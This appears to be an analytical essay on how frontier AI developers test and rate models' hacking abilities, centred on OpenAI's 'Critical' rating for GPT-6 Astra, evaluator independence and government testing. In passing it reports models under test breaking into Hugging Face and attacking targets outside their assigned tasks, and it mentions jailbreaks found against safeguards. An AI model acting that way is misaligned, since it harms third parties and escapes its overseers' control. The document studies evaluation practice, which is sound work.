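None of these definitions specifies a test or a score, so applying them requires judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" leave each developer to decide how much help to an attacker is too much, and that there is little agreement on what counts as good security practice.

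Some definitions are easier to test than others. To apply Google DeepMind's, someone has to estimate how much extra harm attackers would do with the model, which no hacking test measures. OpenAI's refers to things testers can observe, but doesn't say how many systems count as "many". One of Meta's thresholds, more concrete still, is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, with every patch installed and more than a password needed to log in. Zero Energy resembles such a network, but it was small and lacked recent updates, so people could still disagree about whether even its results meet the threshold.

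OpenAI published threshold scores for some of its biology tests but none for its cyber tests. On a biology test about finding errors in laboratory procedures, the threshold is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. OpenAI calls these thresholds "indicative" and expects to revise some of them.

A fixed score threshold would make a decision easier for outsiders to check, but a flaw in the test could make the decision wrong. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a perfect score on ExploitBench, Astra could have reached it partly by reproducing exploits from its training data. It scored 39% on the replacement test, which would have been well below the same threshold. A developer that relies on judgement can allow for such problems, but outsiders can't predict which results would change its decision.

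The Forum proposes combining several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests focusing on the steps that hold attackers back, such as finding a zero-day, writing complex malware or taking over a hardened target, and asking whether the model does them much better than other available tools. It admits that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough.

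### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

A model can't exploit a flaw by accident very often, but it can easily fail for reasons that have nothing to do with ability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if the model has the ability) / P(result if it lacks it)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The token budget is small and the harness is poor, so a model with the ability would pass the test only 40% of the time. A model without it would pass 1% of the time, through luck or an undetected shortcut. A pass would raise the probability that the model has the ability to about 98%, while a failure would lower it only to about 38%.

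Better elicitation makes a failed test stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested. Suppose evaluators start with a 50% probability that the model has the ability. If a model with the ability would pass 95% of the time and one without it would never pass, a failure lowers that probability to about 5%. Contamination and cheating make a pass weaker evidence that the model has the ability. If a model with the ability would pass 40% of the time and one without it 20%, a pass raises the probability from 50% to only 67%.

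A model can fail a task harder than the threshold and still be above the threshold. To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs strong evidence that the model can't do an easier task, one that any model with the ability could do. This evidence was easy to get when models failed beginners' puzzles, because a model that couldn't solve those was very unlikely to break into a hardened browser. Now that the best models pass most of the easier tests, developers have lost their most convincing evidence of safety.

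A success, on the other hand, proves an ability only against targets like the one in the test. In April 2026, Mythos Preview took over AISI's weakly defended network, but AISI could not say whether the model could do the same to a well-defended one. Quinn, writing for the technology news site digit.fyi, concluded that it was still unclear whether the model posed the fundamental threat that Anthropic claimed. That was a fair reading of the range results, but uncertainty about a dangerous ability is a reason to take and maintain precautions.

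### Did GPT-6 Astra meet the definition of "Critical"?

OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra before it had firm evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first decision to 6 August, while Astra was still in development. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet new security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later.

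The definition has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. Most of OpenAI's benchmarks are of limited use for testing the condition about zero-days. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both supply a known flaw, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find new ones. However, Astra happened to use two zero-days on OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench.

An internal test called Sandbox Bench is more relevant. It has 22 targets, such as programs that open files or control a network's outgoing traffic, and all but one of their flaws were zero-days. Astra broke into ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. But OpenAI modelled the targets on the first layer of its own defences, which it doesn't rely on to contain a model, so it isn't clear that they count as "hardened" systems under the definition.

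The most direct evidence came from tests supervised by OpenAI's experts. The experts gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened software, some common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to find and exploit new flaws. They could step in to maintain safety and check results, but could not suggest ideas or directions.

In the browser test, Astra produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

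These are impressive results, but it takes some interpretation to get from them to the definition:

- **"Many" systems.** OpenAI describes two expert-led successes in detail, on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests add zero-days in phones and a widely used database, which makes the claim to breadth more convincing.
- **"Hardened" systems.** Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It had switched off the browser's content sandbox in its own test, so the exploit that Astra found there would not have been enough for a complete attack.
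- **"Without human intervention".** The experts did send Astra back to work on the browser. They gave it a new target rather than a hint about how to succeed, so this is a small departure from the condition.

OpenAI's successes still count despite Irregular's failures. OpenAI's experts used a large team of helper agents and let Astra work for more than a day, and one genuine success against a hardened browser outweighs several failures under other conditions. Irregular's Elite group also contained only seven tasks, and failing all seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. The failures do suggest that Astra can't reliably defeat hardened systems. OpenAI does not report how many hardened targets its experts tried or how often Astra failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate from its two successes either.

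Outsiders also can't check the expert-led tests, because OpenAI is withholding the products' names and the details of the exploits while the makers fix the flaws. That is a good reason, but it leaves readers dependent on OpenAI's summaries, which differ on one point. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws to take over the operating system, while the system card two days later describes an exploit that used one flaw. Readers can't resolve the difference, though it doesn't affect the rating.

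OpenAI seems to have been right to treat Astra as Critical. The evidence that it had exploited new flaws in well-protected software was strong, and the remaining doubt was mostly about the word "many". If the rating was too high, it caused some unnecessary delay and friction for users. Waiting for enough successes to remove all doubt would have meant developing and perhaps releasing a dangerous model with weaker protection.

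In December, AISI provided outside support for the rating, reporting that its results on Zero Energy were consistent with Critical for both Astra models. The results mainly concern the other condition, carrying out a whole attack from a general goal, which OpenAI's exploit tests had hardly addressed. AISI reported them three months after the release, too late to inform the decision.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

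After rating Astra as Critical, OpenAI had to judge separately whether its safeguards were adequate. It considered two ways the model could cause serious harm: a criminal or a hostile state could use it, or it could attack something by itself. OpenAI's worst cases include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

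To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests and added several layers of automated checks. One monitors the model's internal activity for patterns that tend to precede harmful output. If it finds them, it withholds the text from the user while another system examines it. To limit unauthorised actions by the model, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and tool use, and can pause or end a task. Astra doesn't need approval for each step, so it may do damage before the monitoring stops it.

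OpenAI also limits who can use Astra's strongest hacking skills. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit under the normal safeguards, but 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. This large difference makes vetting those users very important, and OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the risks it considered.

In a test of safeguards, one working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Four private firms tested Astra's safeguards with more access than ordinary users have and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. To judge how serious a cyber jailbreak is, OpenAI checks how well the jailbroken model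 does on ExploitBench, because some jailbreaks also make the model worse at the task.

The same caution applies to tests of the model's own behaviour. To simulate the conditions that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI put tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than Sol did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

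OpenAI did not name a score that the safeguards had to reach, just as it had not named one for the capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a fuller internal report, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model. It is hard to say how much of that delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in. It had paused some training for two weeks after the break-in, including part of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

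### Does a high score mean that more people can attack?

The Frontier Model Forum finds that most developers' cyber thresholds address two dangers: models helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models carrying out whole attacks by themselves. Two RAND studies from 2026 show that these dangers are closely connected.

AISI commissioned the earlier study, which directly measured how much AI models help people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial conducted between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical training. Half had access to 2025 AI models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not. Participants attempted three multi-stage attacks.

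AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of an attack. The researchers think this may reflect basic skills or the motivation to continue. Novices who completed a task did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

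A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is zero. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups could have been as large as 22 percentage points. The real benefit to novices on the easiest attack could then have been anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points. The harder attacks provide even less information because almost nobody completed them, with or without AI.

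The trial also measured models with their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. Keeping safeguards on is right for estimating what ordinary users could do in 2025, but it may underestimate what a determined attacker with a good jailbreak could have done.

The results were out of date by the time they appeared in May 2026. RAND's researchers had since given the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that runs Anthropic's models as agents, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. RAND reports that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers put no real hacking knowledge in their prompts and otherwise helped only by dealing with processes that had stopped responding.

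The two studies don't measure how AI's help to novices changed over time, because the second had no novices in it. RAND infers that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same result. That is plausible given how little the researchers did, but a beginner might choose a bad target, misunderstand the output or give up. The studies also used different models in different ways. Participants in the trial had to understand a chatbot's advice and act on it, whereas an agent acts by itself. RAND did not test the 2025 models as agents, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

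Even so, the comparison weakens one argument for reassurance. Developers could once point out that a high-scoring model didn't help amateurs, because they still had to do most of the work. When an agent does nearly all the work, a test of what the model can do alone is a reasonable guide to how much it could help a novice. Neither study measures the remaining gap between solving RAND's puzzles and attacking a defended company.

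### Was Claude Mythos Preview a real leap?

Anthropic made a different decision about Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June, Epoch AI checked the sceptics' charge of exaggeration against the public evidence, and its conclusion about exploiting flaws differed from its conclusion about finding them.

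For exploitation, it combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both models were ahead of the trend, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain from the index alone. Some sceptics had relied on saturated tests and on results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

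For the index, Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on ExploitGym. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI privately that they thought only 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws would allow full code execution in the default setting. It therefore treated 65% as the maximum score, and found that its conclusions held for any maximum of at least 50%.

The evidence on finding flaws comes from real software, which makes it more relevant to harm but harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model may explain the increase, but Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and a large increase in spending could have produced a similar rise with older models.

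The results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support the more modest view. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to search the code, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Both reports can be right, because a model can be excellent at finding flaws and still find few in code that other good tools have already searched.

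Epoch AI concludes that the leap in exploitation was real and that the gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear. Skill at exploitation also helps with finding flaws, because a model that can write an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is genuine. Both Cloudflare and curl's maintainers noticed that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, which saves defenders hours of checking and would do the same for attackers.

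## Who gains when a test is changed?

OpenAI chose most of the tests it used to judge GPT-6 Astra, ran most of them itself and decided what the results meant. This is the usual arrangement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and which results become public, because they hold the models, logs and data that evaluators need. Developers also stand to gain or lose a good deal from the results.

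### What a score is worth to the developer

A developer whose model scores low on a hacking test saves time and money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the Critical rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and that the monitoring OpenAI added requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI also warned that the checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

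A high rating can also bring legal trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cyber ability. Six days later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards its own policy required at that level and might have broken a new California safety law (Intelligibberish, *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, 2026). The group would not have had this complaint if OpenAI had rated the model lower.

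High scores, on the other hand, can help a developer sell its model. In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work, for a small group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) lists the results in the announcement. The model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, and found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. These figures, which all came from OpenAI, are evidence of danger, but a security team would also want to know them before buying the model.

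A seller can also build its own test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Cisco says it developed an internal benchmark for its new security models because no existing test measured them well enough. That may be true, since many public tests had saturated, but customers can't easily judge a score on a private test written by the seller. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, says that if every model gets 95% on a public test, the companies may be training on it.

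Whether a developer has more reason to want a low score or a high one probably depends on how close the model is to a threshold the developer has not crossed before. If the model only just crosses it, the developer takes on the full burden of new safeguards and gains little extra prestige. The burden is much smaller for later models because the safeguards already exist. OpenAI, for example, had already been running Critical-level safeguards for two months when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The temptation to score low should therefore be greatest the first time a developer approaches a threshold. After that, a high score mostly helps the developer's business.

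Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's policy that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a clause, one developer's carelessness can reduce the burden that a high rating places on another.

Developers also want tests that are quick and cheap, because they usually have a release date to meet. Small token budgets and single attempts save time, but they also lower scores. A team trying to meet a deadline can therefore underestimate a model in the same way as a team trying to keep the score below a threshold, so it is risky to infer a motive from a weak test.

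### Two explanations for a harder test

When the best models score close to 100%, a harder test again shows which is better and how far each can go. It also lowers all their scores. Either result would give a developer reason to replace the test, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about the developer's motive from the replacement alone.

Several changes together are more informative than one. OpenAI describes at least seven changes to its cyber tests in the system card for Astra. The last column is partly an estimate because OpenAI gives the effect of only some of the changes.

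| Change | Reason given | Effect on reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| Retired its internal puzzles and CVE-Bench | Saturation | Removes near-perfect scores |
| Retired VulnLMP, an older evaluation | Newer tests and expert-led work replace it | Unknown |
| Updated ExploitBench's scoring and equipment | Closer match to the public leaderboard | Raises them slightly |
| Rebuilt ExploitBench with recent flaws | Contamination | Lowers them (Astra went from 100% to 39%) |
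| Ran ExploitGym fully offline | Less cheating, fewer ways to escape | Probably lowers them |
| Ran ExploitGym with a token limit but no time limit | Not stated | Probably raises them |
| Added an AI agent to the grading of SEC-bench Pro | The public grader could not reliably tell which flaw a model had used | Unclear |

In this case, the stated reasons for changing the tests are easier to believe than a plan to avoid the threshold. Someone trying to make Astra look weak would probably not have removed the time limit from ExploitGym. OpenAI also published the perfect score on the old ExploitBench next to the much lower one on the new version, and still gave the model its highest rating.

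OpenAI has no published pass mark for cyber ability, so a harder test could have kept Astra below the threshold only by making the model look weaker to the people who decide whether it has crossed it. Outsiders would find that much harder to detect than a change that pushed a score below a published mark.

OpenAI's biology tests do have published thresholds, which makes changes to them easier to check. The company retired two tests of whether a model had reached the Critical level in biology. Astra scored 0% on one, where the threshold was 30%, and 11% on the other, where it was 90%. OpenAI can't have retired the tests to avoid crossing the thresholds, because Astra was far below both. One test was also defective, because some versions of the model had used the name of a variable in its software to work out how many correct answers each question had.

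OpenAI is also considering retiring two easier biology tests, which it says may be saturated. Astra passed both, at least when refusals are counted as successes. A self-interested motive would explain the change as well as saturation does, but OpenAI already treats Astra as High in biology. Dropping the tests would be worrying if a later model with similar abilities received a lower rating.

### The request for a "hard mode"

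In July 2026, Chris Canal, chief executive of EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models for others, told Axios that someone had asked his firm to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find serious, unpublished flaws before exploiting them, a step that other tests of this kind also add.

Canal said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about zero-days on the exploit market, where people sell undisclosed flaws. A single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, which push up the prices.

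At those prices, the flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million for a test of only 20, and $45 million to $90 million for a test the size of ExploitGym. Few evaluators could pay that, and those who did would have to pay again before long. If the buyer reports the flaws to the software's makers, the test will soon stop requiring a model to find anything new, but keeping them secret to preserve the test leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. The money also goes to people who sell to attackers, though Axios doesn't report whether Canal raised this.

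Testers can also build such a test without buying flaws. ZeroPath ran models against the current versions of widely used programs, and Irregular plants no flaws in FrontierCyber. But a target in those tests may have no usable flaw, and buying a flaw removes that doubt. Canal's more expensive design would therefore make failures much more informative, which matters if the test is meant to show that a model is *not* dangerous.

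Canal raised the problem with one frontier AI company, which dismissed his concern. The company told him that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder" and discover new flaws by itself.

The company's reply may have meant that the model could download open-source programs and search them in an isolated environment, which would be reasonable and is much like how ZeroPath's test works. It may instead have meant that the model should look for flaws in live systems, which would put people at risk who had never agreed to take part. Models under test had broken into Hugging Face the week before the article appeared, and agents in one of AISI's cyber tests also acted against real people.

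Even the safe version of the idea has a problem as a way to build a benchmark, because the test would include only flaws that the company's own model had found. Suppose a set of programs contains 100 usable flaws and the model can find 30 of them. A benchmark made from those 30 would give the model a score close to 100%, although it had missed the other 70. Other models would be at a disadvantage, because the test would leave out any flaws that only they could find.

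The story is also weak evidence about anyone's motives. Axios doesn't name the benchmark or say who asked for the harder version, so the request may have come from a government or an insurer, which has no threshold to avoid, rather than a developer. Axios also doesn't name the company that dismissed the concern or say whether that company had made the request. The only account is Canal's, and his firm would have had to do the work. Models at the time were scoring high on routine cyber tests, which is reason enough for someone to want a harder one.

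### Evaluators need the developers' goodwill

Canal could turn down the job, but an evaluator can less easily give up access to the models. In the United States, most testing before release depends on developers volunteering their models. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this partly explains short testing periods, restricted access and expensive benchmarks.

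Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers, and the developer limits how much text can pass through it. Such limits can restrict what an evaluator is able to find. AISI's ten attempts with Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could have used a billion tokens in total. At a hypothetical limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, that test alone could take a week.

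Before Astra's release, AISI, a government institute, tested how easily OpenAI could monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports AISI's caveat that limited testing time reduced the depth of the analysis. AISI could not finish the part in which the model worked as an agent. The tests mattered for Astra's cyber safeguards, which rely on monitoring, although they did not measure hacking ability.

The terms of access can also determine what evaluators publish. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside testers freely publish results from tests they ran independently on the released version. Anything they learned before the release fell under a confidentiality agreement, and they needed the company's approval to publish it (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025)). OpenAI says this protects confidential information, and METR did publish its full report. But the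 released version has its safeguards on, and evaluators usually need special access before release to measure what a model can do without them. The approval rule therefore covers many of the most informative results about danger.

Some testers also depend on developers for money. Irregular sells evaluations to developers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and free tokens. AISI is publicly funded and argues in its trends report that third-party testers often gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. AISI still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

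Developers also influence how outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends how outsiders should design tests of advanced models. OpenAI probably knows more than most evaluators about how to get the best performance from its models, and better elicitation would usually raise scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. But it is still odd for a company to advise on how its own models are tested, and readers should check whether the advice would make a damaging finding more or less likely.

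Evaluators have some bargaining power because they can refuse to run a test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's terms required the company to retain data from the tests, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. Refusing is less effective for evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities. A developer loses some publicity when a prestigious reasoning test isn't run, but it may lose nothing when a test of dangerous capabilities isn't run, unless a government or a large customer insists on it.

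None of these sources shows that an evaluator softened a finding to keep its access. Some show the opposite: AISI published evidence that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than earlier models did, and Irregular reported zero-day exploits by a client's model. Dependence on developers is more likely to make evaluators avoid asking for things that developers don't want to give, and their reports wouldn't show this.

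*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies two gaps that fit this pattern. System cards often leave out how outside testers did their work, and companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. These updates can bring large improvements, as happened between two versions of Mythos Preview. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the final version could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

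A published finding may also change little. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. They found 179 results that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public response in which the company named the finding and took a specific and proportionate step, such as adding a safeguard. Policymakers took up 40 of a slightly wider set of 211 findings, and only one of the 40 led to binding action.

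The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies ignored a finding, because a developer may fix a problem without announcing it or without crediting whoever found it. The reports also cover all kinds of risk, and the abstract gives no separate figure for hacking. But the 86% does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether an evaluation made any difference, which weakens one of the main reasons for a developer to fear a bad result.

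### Do developers' reports support their claims?

The best-known criticism of developers' own testing is *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the safety practices of AI companies. Stein-Perlman makes two main charges. The first is that companies publish test results and say their models are safe, but rarely explain how the results support that conclusion. The second is that companies bring out too little of their models' ability in testing, and share too little for outsiders to tell how much they have missed.

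Of his nine main examples, four concern hacking:

- OpenAI said that its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities because they could not succeed well enough on professional-level puzzles. But its Deep Research model solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never said what score would have been too high.
- Google DeepMind's results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but the company did not state its thresholds or what would change its mind.
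- Anthropic said that it had ruled out catastrophic cyber abilities in Claude Opus 4. On one important set of tests, it reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks. The older model had already passed two of the three.
- Meta badly underestimated its models on the tests that Glazunov and Brand later redid.

Three of the other examples are about biology and two are about AI research. In the most striking one, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow for several attempts. These examples support the general charge that reporting choices can greatly change a score, but they are not evidence about cyber tests.

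The cyber examples support the charge about explanation better than the charge about elicitation. Only Meta's case shows a large underestimate, and Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta reached the right conclusion despite its faulty reasoning.

In reply to Stein-Perlman, one reader defended high thresholds, arguing that the tests leave out things real work requires, such as remembering a long project and learning from it, so a model can score well and still be of little practical use. This was a fair argument in 2025, and RAND's trial of that year's chatbots gave it some support. But Stein-Perlman's complaint was that the companies' reports gave no such argument for their conclusions. Another reader claimed that Claude Sonnet 4 could already find zero-days, and that testers who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. If true, that would count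 against the first reply, but the reader gave no details that anyone could check.

OpenAI's system card for Astra is clearly better than the reports that Stein-Perlman criticised. It states the two conditions for the Critical level, describes the expert-led tests that bear on one of them, and reports an outside firm's results, including the failures. Elicitation has also improved, since Astra had repeated attempts on ExploitBench and helper agents in the expert-led tests. In biology, OpenAI now reports a second score that counts refusals as successes, so that caution doesn't make a model look incapable.

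The central complaint still applies to the cyber results, because OpenAI sets no pass mark for them. Anthropic still relies on comparisons between its own models, at least when it summarises its results. It says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it has released, and that Mythos 5.1 beats Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test (Anthropic). Such comparisons show progress, but a reader also needs to know what either model could do to a real target.

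In 2025, developers argued that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI now says that Astra is capable enough, but that its safeguards make the release acceptable. A report on hacking tests, however thorough, can't establish that those safeguards are sufficient.

A few days of tests on Astra led OpenAI to tighten its security and pause some work with the model, which affected the schedule. This went against Stein-Perlman's prediction that test results would not have much effect on companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release.

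### Has anyone changed a cyber test to avoid a threshold?

Developers have retired, rebuilt and rescored hacking tests and run them under new conditions, and they have documented many of these changes. But there is no published evidence that a developer altered a cyber test to keep a model below one of the developer's own thresholds. People who claim this happens are inferring it from developers' incentives.

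A few documented events could be mistaken for a developer changing a test to lower a model's risk rating. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned missing safeguards, and OpenAI had given that model the higher rating. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety policy as Astra neared the Critical threshold, which deserves scrutiny because it changes the rules. But OpenAI still used the old definition of Critical in September, when it decided that Astra met the threshold.

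The scoring change that comes closest to looking suspicious was in tests of models' ability to do AI research. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved a lot. It later allowed only one attempt, which cuts such a model's chance of passing from 65% to 10%. The change made it easier for a model to appear safe, and Stein-Perlman thinks the original reasoning was right. He doesn't show that the change kept any model below a threshold or that Anthropic made it for that purpose, and a wish to save time and money would explain it equally well.

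There is stronger evidence of developers acting against their short-term interests. OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating in its policy, delayed parts of its development and release, and accepted the burden of extra monitoring. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the same system card that reports Mythos 5.1's strong results, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests. Developers have also helped make the tests harder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google staff worked on ExploitGym, and OpenAI worked to replace a benchmark on which its model had a perfect score.

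The simplest explanation for the Critical rating is that OpenAI believed its test results. GPT-6 Cyber shows that such a rating has some value as advertising, but OpenAI could have advertised the same scores without the rating and avoided paused training runs, a later release and a 20% increase in computing.

One good decision doesn't show how developers generally behave, and the conditions in August 2026 were unusual. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems only weeks earlier, so an implausibly low rating for a stronger model would quickly have attracted attention. A borderline model in a quieter month would be a better test of the company's judgement. If a developer weakened an internal test in those circumstances, before publishing any results from it, outsiders would see only the final version and have nothing to compare it with. The lack of a public case is therefore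 some evidence that developers rarely manipulate tests blatantly, but only weak evidence about whether they make small choices of budget, harness or scoring that suit a release date.

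## What would make the tests more trustworthy?

If a developer quietly chose a small token budget or a lenient scoring rule, outsiders would see only the score. A government institute or another outside party could make those choices instead, or the developer could state them before the test and let others check the records afterwards. Governments and developers have tried some of both, with mixed results.

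### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AISI has the stronger public record of the two main government testers. It publishes its token budgets and numbers of attempts, and it disclosed the configuration error that gave models a head start on Zero Energy. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

This dependence left a gap in April 2026. After AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the model's safeguards. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly run the tests needed to verify this, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The gap would close if developers had to let the evaluator test the exact version they planned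 to launch. An independent check is most useful when safeguards change late, but requiring one then would delay the launch.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, gained access to more models in 2026, while the public learned less about its work. In May, it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments before their release, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The Commerce Department later removed the details from its website (The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*). In June, the White House pressed Meta to join the voluntary reviews, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

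The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. At the end of June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reports (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

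CAISI still publishes some results. NIST's list of its work includes 2026 assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. In earlier years, CAISI published results for American models, such as OpenAI's o1. The change fits the reported pause, but another possible reason is that Chinese developers often let anyone download their models, so CAISI can test those without asking permission. Either way, the public now gets the American government's findings mainly on models that are behind the leading American ones.

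CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. One lost the job after four days in April and the next left in July after three months, according to a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its remit now covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*), while the classified work on hacking has a different leader.

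### What came of the classified benchmark?

President Trump signed the executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

- **A classified benchmark.** Agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
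- **A voluntary framework.** Agencies had to design a way for developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

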